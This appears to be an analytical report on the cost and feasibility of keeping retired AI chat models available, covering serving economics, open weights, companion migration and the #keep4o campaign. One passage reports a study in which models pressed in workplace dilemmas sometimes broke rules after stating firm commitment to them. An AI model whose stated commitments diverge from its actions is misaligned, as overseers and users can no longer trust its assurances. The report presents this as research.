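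Busy models cost less per reply because servers can process many requests together, which is called batching. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights take up 400 gigabytes and a server can read them all 50 times a second. A single user then gets 50 tokens a second. If 60 people are waiting, the server can use each reading to write one token for each of them, producing 3,000 tokens a second at little extra cost. The gain ends when the calculations take longer than the reading, or when conversations fill the spare memory. A popular model has full batches for much of the day, while a model with few users may write a single reply on a machine that could be writing dozens.

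Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which needs only some of the model's weights for each token. This makes a heavily used model cheaper to run, but it saves little on a model with few users because the chips still have to hold all the weights.

A public service also needs more than one copy of the model, because chips fail and engineers take servers offline for repairs. Traffic varies through the day, so a developer that wants fast replies in the evening has to keep enough copies for that peak, and some of them will be mostly idle at dawn.

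Old models also need software maintenance. Engineers keep changing the programs that run a company's models, to suit new chips, fix security holes or add features, and any change can break an old model or slow it down. They can either test every change on every old model or maintain a separate version of the programs for the old ones, which will need its own repairs. Models also differ in the settings they accept. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject unusual values of "temperature", which controls how varied a model's replies are, according to Anthropic. Earlier models accept them, but only through versions of the API from before October 2026. Someone has to keep track of such differences for as long as the old models are available.

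Keeping an old model safe also takes work. People keep finding prompts that get around a model's training, and an old model lacks any training that its successors received to resist them. The developer can put newer filters in front of it but has to check that they work with that model. An old model is less useful than a new one for the most dangerous tasks, such as planning a cyberattack. But even a less capable model can have distressing conversations with users, and one lawsuit over them could cost more than the chips needed to run it.

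### How many subscribers an old model needs

Suppose each subscriber gets 40 replies a day of 300 tokens each, peak traffic is three times the average, and one copy of the model can generate 2,000 tokens a second after allowing for the time spent processing subscribers' messages. Each copy can then serve 4,800 subscribers. The developer keeps one spare for every ten working copies, rounded up, and employs three engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads, to look after software and safety.

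| Subscribers | Working copies | Spare copies | Chips per year | Chips and staff per subscriber per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | $350,400 | $1,850 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1 | $700,800 | $220 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 3 | $4.2 million | $57 |
| 800,000 | 167 | 17 | $32.2 million | $42 |

Claude Pro costs $20 a month, or $17 with annual billing, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*. At $20, each subscriber brings in $240 a year, so the developer breaks even at 8,440 subscribers. At $17, it would need about 10,800.

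Staff cost more than chips for a group of this size. If one engineer could look after the model in half their working time, about 2,500 subscribers would cover the costs. If the model needed two servers per copy, because it was larger or used two bytes per parameter, the number would rise to about 12,100. These are guesses about a model that doesn't exist, but only very different assumptions would push the break-even point into the hundreds of thousands. The last row uses the earlier estimate of 800,000 devoted GPT-4o users, and a small fraction of them could have paid for a model like this one.

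That calculation assumes that everyone would cancel if the developer retired the model. If only one in ten would, keeping the model protects $24 a year per user, while its chips cost about $40 per user in a large group. The developer also avoids the cost of serving the other nine in ten with the successor, which saves $36 per user if the successor costs as much to run. The developer is then $20 per user ahead before it pays the engineers, and needs about 75,000 users to cover their $1.5 million. If the successor costs half as much to run, the developer is only $2 per user ahead and needs 750,000 users.

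A developer can make more money by retiring a model even if the model's users cover its costs. OpenAI could have made money on every GPT-4o subscriber and still expected to make more from those who would stay and use a model that was cheaper to run.

The $2.50 price is a middle figure, as rental prices vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour across providers, and a reserved Amazon server with eight of them at $47.757 an hour. At Amazon's price, a copy would cost $418,000 a year and need about 13,200 subscribers to break even. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group that includes the H100 and weaker chips. A large developer signs long contracts for thousands of chips and probably pays less than Amazon's listed price.

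### Why falling token prices overstate the relief

The cost of running an old model would almost disappear by 2029 if it fell as fast as AI prices have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a copy's yearly cost of $175,200 would fall to $1.40 in three years.

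The price declines Epoch measured won't make an old model cheaper to keep running, because Epoch tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score, and that was usually a new one. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 could beat its score on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.12. Switching to Phi 4 saved more than 99% for people who only needed the answers, but it saved nothing for people who wanted to keep using GPT-4.

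*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, found a much slower decline in the cost of running an entire test. A lower price per token can still mean a larger bill, because many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

| | Epoch AI | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Price measured | A million tokens | A full run of the test |
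| Period | About three years, to early 2025 | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Models that reason at length | Left out | Included |
| Yearly fall in price at a given score | By a factor of 9 to 900, with a median of 50 | By a factor of about 5 to 10 |
| Part due to better algorithms | Not estimated | A factor of about 3 |

Dates alone don't explain the difference. When Epoch used only data from January 2024 onwards, its median rose to 200. Epoch also checked the cost of whole tests in a few cases and found declines nearly as steep as those in token prices; the largest gap was 200 against 400. Gundlach and colleagues had many more models for each test, so their estimate is the better guide, though it is still imprecise. On the science questions, their central figure was 5.3, with a 90% range of 2.4 to 11.5.

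They also divided that figure into its causes. Open-weight models face more competition, because any company can host them, so their prices should stay close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues took the difference between the decline for all models and the decline for open ones as the effect of competition. They then removed the effect of cheaper chips, using an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. On the science questions, this gives

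5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (chips) × 1.15 (competition)

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of running an old model. Competition lowers what companies charge, but not what a model costs to run. The largest factor, algorithms, includes better serving software, such as programs that fill batches more efficiently, which can help any model. It also includes better training data and new designs, which help only models that haven't been trained yet.

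*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies two more sources of savings that an old model can't share, because both require a new set of weights. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. In overtraining, it trains a small model for much longer than would normally be economical, so that it performs like a larger one. Both methods use more computation for training so that inference needs less. The paper cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation can cut inference computation to about a tenth.

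If only chips improved, and their cost fell by 30% a year, a $175,200 copy would cost about $60,000 after three years. If the full factor of 5.3 a year applied, it would cost about $1,200. The cost for an old model would probably be much closer to $60,000, though better serving software could lower it further. That saving would be useful, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of engineers, which was already the larger expense for a small group.

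Closed developers almost never cut the price of an existing model, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data. But a company can keep its price high while its costs fall. Open-weight models have had price cuts. In Epoch's data, the price of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, fell from $0.20 to $0.13 per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that some old models became more expensive, usually because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them.

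A developer can capture more of the savings in two ways, both of which change the model. It can store each parameter in fewer bits, though this could make the replies worse. At half a byte per parameter, the example model would fit on four chips. Or it can distil the old model into a smaller one with the same manner, but this would probably satisfy only users who love the persona rather than the particular model.

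### What else the chips could be doing

In 2026 there were hardly any unwanted old chips to move an old model to, even though chips are expected to lose value as they age. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. That increase adds about $46,000 to the yearly cost of the example copy.

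SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps customers find chips to rent, attributed the rise to demand for coding agents, open-weight models and generated video. Half the suppliers it asked for a small cluster of older chips had none left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some committed through 2028. The firm profits from a busy rental market, but other sources report the same trend. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cited data that put H100 rental at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. By autumn, even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

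However, Sarı found that the median posted price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. Posted prices are weaker evidence than contracts, though, and the set of listings changed from month to month.

A chip shortage matters to devoted users because the chips running their model could earn more running something else. Suppose a developer could earn $6 an hour from each chip by running its newest model. Each copy of the old model would then cost it $245,000 a year in lost income, on top of the $175,200. Keeping the old model for 100,000 subscribers would cost $11.6 million instead of $5.7 million. The $24 million they pay would still justify that if all of them would otherwise leave, but the developer could afford far fewer subscribers who would stay anyway.

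New models also keep needing more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as any fixed level of performance got cheaper. If that continues, developers will have a profitable use for every chip they can get, and falling prices won't free many for old models. According to the iXBT report, greater efficiency can also increase the total demand for chips by making AI cheap enough for more purposes.

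It is uncertain how long the shortage will last. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects supplies of memory chips to stay tight through 2027. In the two years after that, new factories could catch up or demand could fall short of expectations. SemiAnalysis noted that many investors still expected a glut. If one came and an H100 cost $1 an hour, the example copy would cost $70,000 a year and would displace very little other work. A glut like that would help devoted users more than any plausible improvement in serving software.

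### Whether cost grows with the number of models

Anthropic says it retires models because cost and complexity grow roughly linearly with the number it serves. The example partly supports this. Each additional model needs two copies and some engineers, which together cost about $1.85 million a year even if few people use it. The cost of handling traffic grows much less, because someone talking to an old model isn't talking to a new one at the same time.

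Critics of retirement reply that a developer can use fewer chips for a model as its users leave, so an unpopular model should cost little to run. This holds until the model is down to its last two copies. They also argue that most of the burden is maintaining software, which a company could avoid by packaging the model with its programs and leaving the package unchanged. That would save a lot of work, but the company would still have to replace the chips eventually and sometimes fix a security hole in the package.

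They also object that when Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still used more than many newer models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. That is a good argument that low demand wasn't the reason. But it fits Anthropic's stated aim of making room for new models, because retiring a heavily used model frees more chips than retiring a little-used one.

The critics have a stronger case about the total cost, which grows linearly with the number of models but is still small. Anthropic lists 20 retired models, counting each version separately. At $1.85 million each, keeping all of them running would cost $37 million a year, or about 0.1% of the revenue it reported for the first nine months of 2026 alone. This estimate leaves out heavy use, and Anthropic's models may be several times larger than the example, but the company could afford even ten times as much.

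Keeping old models running also takes engineers' time, which is harder to buy than chips. The engineers who know how to do it are the same people who make new models fast. Complexity could also grow faster than the number of models if each new feature has to work with every model still running. Anthropic's statement is probably accurate, and it is a good reason not to keep every model, but a weak reason to retire three or four of the best-loved ones.

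### The options that developers use

The cheapest way to preserve a model is to store its weights. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 400 gigabytes costs $96 a year, less than a thousandth of the cost of one running copy. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from the time of the promise on. When it retires a model, the company also interviews the model and writes a report on its development and use, which it stores with the weights. Anthropic called the promise a small, low-cost first step that leaves it able to bring models back. It hopes to do so "at some point" and has given no date.

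The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported that Anthropic made a special case of Claude Opus 3. The conditions on access limit the cost, because free users can't flood the model with messages and the company can see in advance who will use the API, though it said it would approve API requests liberally.

Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, after the model said in its retirement interview that it would like to share its reflections outside conversations with users. It was to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review each essay before posting it but wouldn't edit it, and would refuse to publish one only for a strong reason. The newsletter is the cheapest part of the arrangement, since a server that writes 50 tokens a second needs 40 seconds for an essay of 2,000 tokens. It may please people who are fond of Opus 3, but it doesn't let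 them talk to the model.

The people who want to keep a model can also pay for its chips directly. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, in which case the customer pays for idle hours. In the example, 730 people paying $20 a month each could cover one copy, but not a spare or any engineers. That is a small enough group to organise, but OpenAI has made the offer to developers and decides case by case whether to accept.

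Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own services and, according to Anthropic, set their own retirement dates. A Claude model may remain available there for a while after Anthropic has retired it. Some critics want to create a foundation that would look after retired models without revealing their weights. Both arrangements need the developer's consent, unlike outside hosting of a model whose weights the developer has already published.

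Google's approach costs even less than dedicated capacity. From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This helps businesses, whose software keeps working, but not users devoted to Gemini 2.5 Pro for its character, who get a different model under the old name.

A developer could also run an old model for only part of the day. If the example copy ran for six hours a day and its chips did other work the rest of the time, it would cost about $44,000 a year. The switch would be quick, since loading 400 gigabytes at ten gigabytes a second takes 40 seconds. Users would have to accept limited hours, or book sessions in advance and pay for them. Setting this up well would take skilled engineers weeks or months, which may be why developers have preferred to offer either full service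 or none.

### How Anthropic treated later Claude models

Opus 3 hasn't become a precedent so far. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026, Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November. It retired Sonnet 4.5 despite a petition to save it, reported in IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*. It plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. In its list of deprecations, Anthropic tells users of all five models to move to a newer one and doesn't mention continued access.

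That omission proves little by itself, because the list doesn't mention the continued access to Opus 3 either. The notice periods are better evidence. Anthropic announced the retirement of Opus 3 189 days ahead, but gave each of the later models 60 to 62 days' notice, when its minimum is 60. An earlier version of Anthropic's list gave the earliest date each of them might be retired. Opus 4.1 was retired on exactly that date, and the others were or will be retired within about two months of theirs. It looks as if Anthropic retires models routinely to clear space, without considering whether a particular one deserves an exception.

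Anthropic may yet bring some of them back, but it passed over four models in six months while its revenue was growing rapidly. If money had been the main obstacle, the second exception should have been easier to make than the first. Shortages of chips and engineers are a better explanation, and possibly nobody at the company felt as strongly about Opus 4.1.

### Whether long-term access will become normal

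Long-term access counts as normal here if, at the end of 2029, at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let any paying customer use most of the main chat models they have retired since the start of 2026. The customer must get the original model, not a successor under the old name, and access must not depend on a negotiated contract.

The probability of this is about 10%. The cost per model is small for companies of this size and will fall as chips get cheaper. But the companies would have to reverse their current practice. OpenAI gave the last ordinary versions of GPT-4o half the notice its own policy called for, Google sends requests to newer models, and Anthropic has gone back to retiring models on schedule. Chips will probably be scarce for at least the first year of the period. A company that keeps many old models also keeps their legal risks.

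There is about a 25% chance that one of the three will do it alone. Most of that probability comes from Anthropic, which has said it wants to and has kept the weights. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will keep another retired chat model open to paying customers for a year or more, as Anthropic intended with Opus 3. This is more likely because keeping a single model open takes only a few servers and an executive who wants to keep it, and the companies will retire dozens of models before the end of 2029.

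Cheaper upkeep makes it easier for a developer to be generous, and most of these outcomes would count as accommodation by the standard used for Opus 3. It also lowers the number of cancellations that would make keeping a model worthwhile, from perhaps tens of thousands to a few thousand. Devoted users would then spend enough to change the decision, if they really would leave and the developer believed it.

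## Open weights and many hosts

A developer that holds the only copies of an old model's weights can still switch the model off, however cheap it becomes to run. Once the developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses that power. It can delete the files from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can make more. Any company with suitable chips can then offer the model if the licence allows it. Users who run the model themselves can also refuse updates, because nobody else can replace the files on their machines.

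This permanence preserves a model's faults too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. If it had published those weights, people who enjoyed the flattery could have kept the model, and anyone could have trained away its remaining safeguards. A developer that keeps an old model available only on its own servers can still withdraw it later.

### What still limits users

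Most people can't run a large model at home. A gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, if the user stores each parameter in half a byte. A model with 400 billion parameters stored the same way would need about 200 gigabytes, so most of its users would have to rent a server or use a hosting company.

Running a model also takes skill. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies on the Chinese social network RedNote. The posts date from April to August 2026, when several companies withdrew custom companions as new national rules took effect. When one commenter recommended rebuilding a companion locally, another replied that they didn't have a computer. Someone who described a local setup said it had limited ability to start conversations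 and that familiar emotional exchanges took work to reproduce.

A hosting company solves both problems, but its customers depend on it. It can drop an old model that few people use, as some hosts of open models have done. Another host can then take over, which isn't possible with a closed model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) counted more than 60 companies offering models through the marketplace OpenRouter. Hosts also have to respect licences, some of which restrict commercial use, while a person at home can ignore a licence with little risk of being noticed. App stores and payment firms can cut a host off from customers or income, but they can't stop someone from running a model on their own computer.

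Users could reach a model that nobody can retire in three ways:

| Route | What users get | Whose consent they need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with an open model | The original weights | Nobody's, once the weights are public | People seldom plan to become attached |
| Get a retired model's weights released | The original weights, without the rest of the service | The developer's | The developer has good reasons to refuse |
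| Rebuild the persona on an open model | An imitation | Nobody's, if they saved enough material | It may not feel like the same companion |

### Starting with an open model

Many people already talk to characters on open models. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, focusing on the year to November 2025. By the end of that period, open models handled about a third of the traffic. Role-play made up about 52% of that third, or about 17% of all traffic. Closed models' share of all role-play fell from roughly 70% in May to 42% in the latest weeks.

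These figures cover all role-play, which includes much more than companionship. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, never saw the conversations. Software sorted about 0.25% of prompts by topic, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Across open and closed models, it classified nearly 60% of role-play as games, 16% as resources for writers and 15% as adult content. Many companion chats begin with a description of a character, so the software may have classified some of them as games.

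Tokens are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A chat program usually sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every new message, so one person in a long role-play can use as many tokens as dozens of people asking short questions. On the other hand, OpenRouter can't count conversations with models run on home computers, where small open models are especially common. The figures are a year old. Programming grew from about 11% of all OpenRouter traffic to more than half during 2025, and role-play's share of open-model use may have fallen since.

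The strongest closed models still led the strongest open ones in autumn 2026, but a lead in mathematics or programming matters little to someone who wants a companion. The shift in role-play is more relevant, and suggests that by late 2025 many users found open models good enough for talking to characters, or preferred them for their weaker content filters.

Models that run on home computers are further behind. Phi 4, the small Microsoft model that beat GPT-4's score on a set of science questions, has 14 billion parameters and fits on a gaming graphics card. Microsoft published its weights about 22 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. If that gap persisted, a good home computer at the end of 2029 would run a model that matches the closed models of early 2028 on similar tests. But one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend, and a small model may do better on a test than in a long conversation.

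People would also have to choose the open model before they became attached to another one. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) interviewed people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots, and none said they had set out to find a romantic partner. Several had first used the chatbot for job applications, work advice or creative writing, and the relationship grew from there. People who begin this way will mostly use whichever chatbot they already have, which is usually closed.

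### Releasing a retired model

A developer could give devoted users the original model by publishing its weights after retirement, as petitioners have asked OpenAI to do with GPT-4o. There is some precedent, since xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after newer versions had replaced it.

The commercial objection to releasing a model's weights weakens as the model ages. Rivals would learn little from a five-year-old model, and few paying customers would choose it over a current one. But the legal objection may last. Families are suing OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o, and the company would find it hard to defend in court a permanent release of the same model with safeguards that anyone could remove. Anthropic's concern for the possible welfare of its models gives it a further reason to hesitate.

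Even a release might disappoint the people who asked for it. The weights wouldn't include ChatGPT's memory feature or system prompt. OpenAI would also have to choose a version, and the last dated one, from November 2024, isn't the one people knew from ChatGPT. According to Wu, the company said in March 2025 that it planned a dated version with the later improvements, but none followed.

### Rebuilding a companion on another model

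Users usually move a companion to a new model by saving old conversations, writing down the companion's character and their shared history, and giving all this to the new model as instructions. A history of 35,000 messages averaging 40 tokens each would come to 1.4 million tokens, more than most models can process at once, so the user would have to write a summary or add software that looks up relevant passages.

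A transcript doesn't carry everything over from one model to another. As a model reads a conversation, it computes a set of internal numbers for each token, and these are only meaningful to the weights that produced them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a new model therefore has to read the same words and build its own representations, which may have different content. This helps explain why the same transcript can produce a different character. The paper goes on to argue that a conversation which passes between models has involved more than one mind, but the technical point doesn't depend on that conclusion.

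The people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Le Chat, and in one case to a local model. Most copied over long memory logs and custom instructions. One said that her companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though perhaps less poetically. Another, who moved to Gemini, accepted that his companion would be a little different. Users also described Claude as kind but less spontaneous than GPT-4o, and Grok as having a "frat-boy" manner. The interviewees still had AI companions, so the interviews probably missed many people who had tried to move one and given up.

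The Chinese removals tested the method on a larger scale. Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features on 15 July 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Doubao gave users three months to transfer characters to Maoxiang, a sister app whose servers weren't connected to Doubao's. Many users found their own ways to move them. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes a woman who paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and rebuilt her companion in a role-play app within days. She was happy, although the new version talked only about her life, never its own, and no longer told her to go to bed because it had no sense of time.

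Sixth Tone interviewed a woman who had also exchanged about 35,000 messages with a companion modelled on a former boyfriend. By September she had tried both the Maoxiang transfer and a paid rebuild, and said the companion never felt the same. She may be the woman in the earlier account, in which case her early satisfaction didn't last.

Other users moved their companions to programs on their own computers. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting the conversations. 凤凰网 reported that more than 200 people saved his tutorial and that dozens commented that they had brought their companions back. People whose attempts failed had less reason to comment, and a companion that works at first may disappoint later.

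Effort varied as much as the results. In 钛媒体's *那些赛博“失恋”的年轻人*, one woman spent nearly 30 hours exporting her chats and planned to connect them to a model through an API. She would still depend on a supplier, a risk that a RedNote user in Yuan and colleagues' study warned about. Another woman recovered about 100,000 characters of conversation with a friend's help but refused to rebuild her companion, because she thought some details would always differ on another platform and it would no longer be him.

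Yuan and colleagues found similar disagreement on RedNote. One user could still talk naturally with a transferred companion that had kept the details of their past. Another felt that she had lost her lover for a second time. The researchers chose posts for variety, so the study doesn't show how common each experience was. Users looked for several things at once, including shared memories, a familiar manner and messages that the companion sent unprompted. Some of these depend on the software around the model. A programmer could give a rebuilt companion a clock or let it send the first message, but no such addition would make a different model produce the same words.

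### Testing whether behaviour carries over

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this kind of transfer under controlled conditions. They gave three open models the same persona and memories, then pressed each to break the rules in workplace dilemmas. The models followed the rules in 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8% of cases. The best model's lead over each of the others was larger than chance would easily explain, though only just in one comparison, and the other two behaved alike. The persona and memories raised the best model's score by 5.8 percentage points and had no clear effect on the others.

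These differences are small, and following company rules is very different from being someone's partner. The researchers also asked each model before each dilemma how it would handle pressure, and the answers are more useful for judging companions. Every model strongly committed to the rules in every run, including the runs in which it then broke them. A rebuilt companion's assurance that it is still the same is therefore weak evidence that it is. Telling the models that their identity was unchanged after an update made no measurable difference.

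Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray which found that memories in a fixed format transferred reliably between models, but condensed notes in ordinary language did not. With the notes, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 percentage points depending on the direction of the move. Users who condense years of conversation into a few pages are using the less reliable format.

Even the original weights don't guarantee a stable character. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models gradually drifted from an assigned persona over long conversations, even though the model hadn't changed. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), members of a Reddit community reported that their companions' personalities changed within a single version. Someone who has just moved a companion will be watching for differences and may blame the move for lapses they would once have overlooked. The interviews and forum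 posts can't correct for this, because the users always knew which companion they were talking to.

Users could bring the imitation closer by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, to reproduce the old companion's replies. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a method for phones whose built-in model is about to change. The phone stores the old personalised model's answers to a set of prompts, and a new adapter is trained to give similar answers on the new model. GPT-4o's users never had the model on their own machines, but while it was available they could have asked it thousands of questions and saved the replies. After a retirement, users have only the replies they kept. The best imitations will therefore probably come from people who prepare early, and users now have several retirements to learn from.

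As with Soulmate's users, much depends on whether people believe a companion can move at all. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many users treated the model as a medium through which their companion spoke. For these users, rebuilding a companion already works tolerably well and should work better by 2029.

### Whether open companions relieve the pressure on closed developers

If devoted users could get a good companion on an open model, closed developers might have less to fear from them, because the people most willing to campaign would leave instead. Hirschman saw this risk in any organisation that is easy to leave, because the members who care most about quality go first and nobody is left to press for improvement. A developer might even welcome the departures, since some of these users bring legal risk.

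A good open alternative can instead give users more leverage while they are still deciding whether to switch, because it makes their threat to cancel more credible. Suppose that a closed model has 100,000 devoted subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and that 10% would cancel if the developer retired it. The developer would lose $2.4 million a year. If a good open companion raised that share to 50%, the loss would be $12 million. But suppose that 70,000 subscribers have already moved to the open companion when the developer announces the retirement. The remaining 30,000 didn't want to switch, and if 10% of them cancel, the developer loses only $720,000 a year. An open companion therefore gives users the most leverage if they wait and leave together rather than switching one by one.

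Users who find something better will probably leave one by one. They don't need to coordinate, and they have little reason to keep paying for the old service just to strengthen a threat to leave. The developer would also find it hard to tell these losses from ordinary cancellations.

The effect may be small, however, because few #keep4o campaigners talked of moving elsewhere. Lai thinks this is because they saw the companion as part of ChatGPT, which they also relied on for work and study. Programmers are also reluctant to leave. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects replaced retired models. Of the 2,236 changes that named a destination, only 8% went to a different provider, and projects that reported breakage were no more likely to leave.

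Open-weight companions will therefore probably ease the pressure on closed developers a little. They will attract people with technical skill and people who believe a companion can be moved elsewhere, some of whom would otherwise have been useful campaign organisers. The campaigners who remain will be more convinced that their model is irreplaceable, but they will have less to threaten the developer with.

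### How likely these outcomes are

There is about a 7% chance that, by the end of 2029, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI will publish the weights of a previously closed chat model that users had publicly campaigned to keep. xAI has published old weights, but its old models haven't inspired campaigns on the scale of #keep4o. OpenAI has the best-loved model and the strongest legal reasons to keep it private. Most of that 7% is the chance that the lawsuits end and OpenAI decides a very old model is harmless enough to give away. If OpenAI did so because of pressure from devoted users, the release would count as a constraint.

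A large devoted community on an open model is more likely, at about 30%. Such a community would have at least 100,000 people who regularly use one open model, or close variants of it, as a companion and stay with it for a year or more after its developer releases a successor. Demand for characters on open models is already large, and no company could end such a community by withdrawing the model.

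Loyalty to a single set of weights is the harder condition to meet. By late 2025 no open model had more than about a quarter of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, and new ones could gain a large share within weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some users left DeepSeek's models and returned a few months later, which suggests that they had compared the alternatives and preferred the original. DeepSeek's traffic was mostly role-play and casual chat, so some of those who returned may have been attached to a character. But people who can carry a persona from one open model to the next have less reason to stay with the old one, and fewer of them will care which weights they are using as personas become easier to move.

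## Organised user movements

People devoted to a closed model can't keep it running themselves, so they have to persuade its developer, and one person's complaint rarely does that. The #keep4o movement is the best-documented organised campaign of this kind. Its supporters were still campaigning eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, though they had won nothing since August 2025. Whether they can turn that persistence into power depends on their numbers, what they want, and what they can threaten or offer.

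### What the two main studies found

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and closely agreed on how to classify them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a working routine built around how the model behaved. Some posts did both, and most fitted none of the researchers' categories.

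Lai also tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to appeal to their rights when protesting. A program searched each post for words about losing a choice and words about users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also mentioned rights, compared with 14.9% of the others (risk ratio 1.85, 95% range 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that described the loss more bluntly, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Lai found no clear link between lost choice and the language of grief or betrayal.

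The finding is plausible but fragile. The higher ratio depends on the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", of which 16 mentioned rights. The 41 posts with wording one step milder mentioned rights no more often than the rest of the sample. Accounts averaged about four posts each, so a few angry people may have written many of those 31. The two kinds of language also overlap in meaning, since someone who complains of being forced will often mention consent.

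Lai presents the link as an association, but the #keep4o movement restated it in its February press release as a claim that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's data can't support that claim, because everyone in the sample was already posting under the hashtag.

Wu studied 61,846 posts in 38 languages over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. The categories covered people's demands and their reasons for keeping GPT-4o, which were chiefly trust, the model's manner and users' rights. The table covers the 27,560 posts with at least one demand, and a post could have up to three.

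| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Explanations and accountability from the company | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to rerouting and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control over which model one uses | 20% |
| An end to the stigma attached to GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Rights or welfare for users or AI | 12% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
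| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

OpenAI could meet the most common demand without offering GPT-4o. About 16,000 posts asked only for something other than access to the model, three times as many as asked for access alone. Such demands could help the movement find allies, because people who never cared about GPT-4o may still want a company to explain its decisions. They could also let OpenAI satisfy part of the movement with small concessions.

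These percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, not the classification of demands. Five language models and one person recoded 200 posts, and their agreement on the six main reasons was reasonable, between 0.61 and 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

It is also unclear how independent Wu is of the movement. In May 2026, before Wu's paper appeared, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a "case file" for OpenAI that cited an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts from the same months. The campaigners evidently had early results from the same data, so their figures don't independently confirm Wu's. The case file put complaints about the lack of an equivalent replacement at 18%, compared with 28% in the paper. Different coding rules may explain the gap, in which case the results depend heavily on those rules.

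### What the campaigners have tried

The movement's largest petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, dates from April 2025, before OpenAI first removed the model. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* put it at 21,900 signatures shortly after the February retirement, and a Change.org topic page titled *4o* listed 23,689 by late May. On 11 October it had 23,930, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The petition gained about 1,800 signatures in the three months after the retirement and only 241 in the next four and a half. Its total equals about one signature for every 33,000 weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025.

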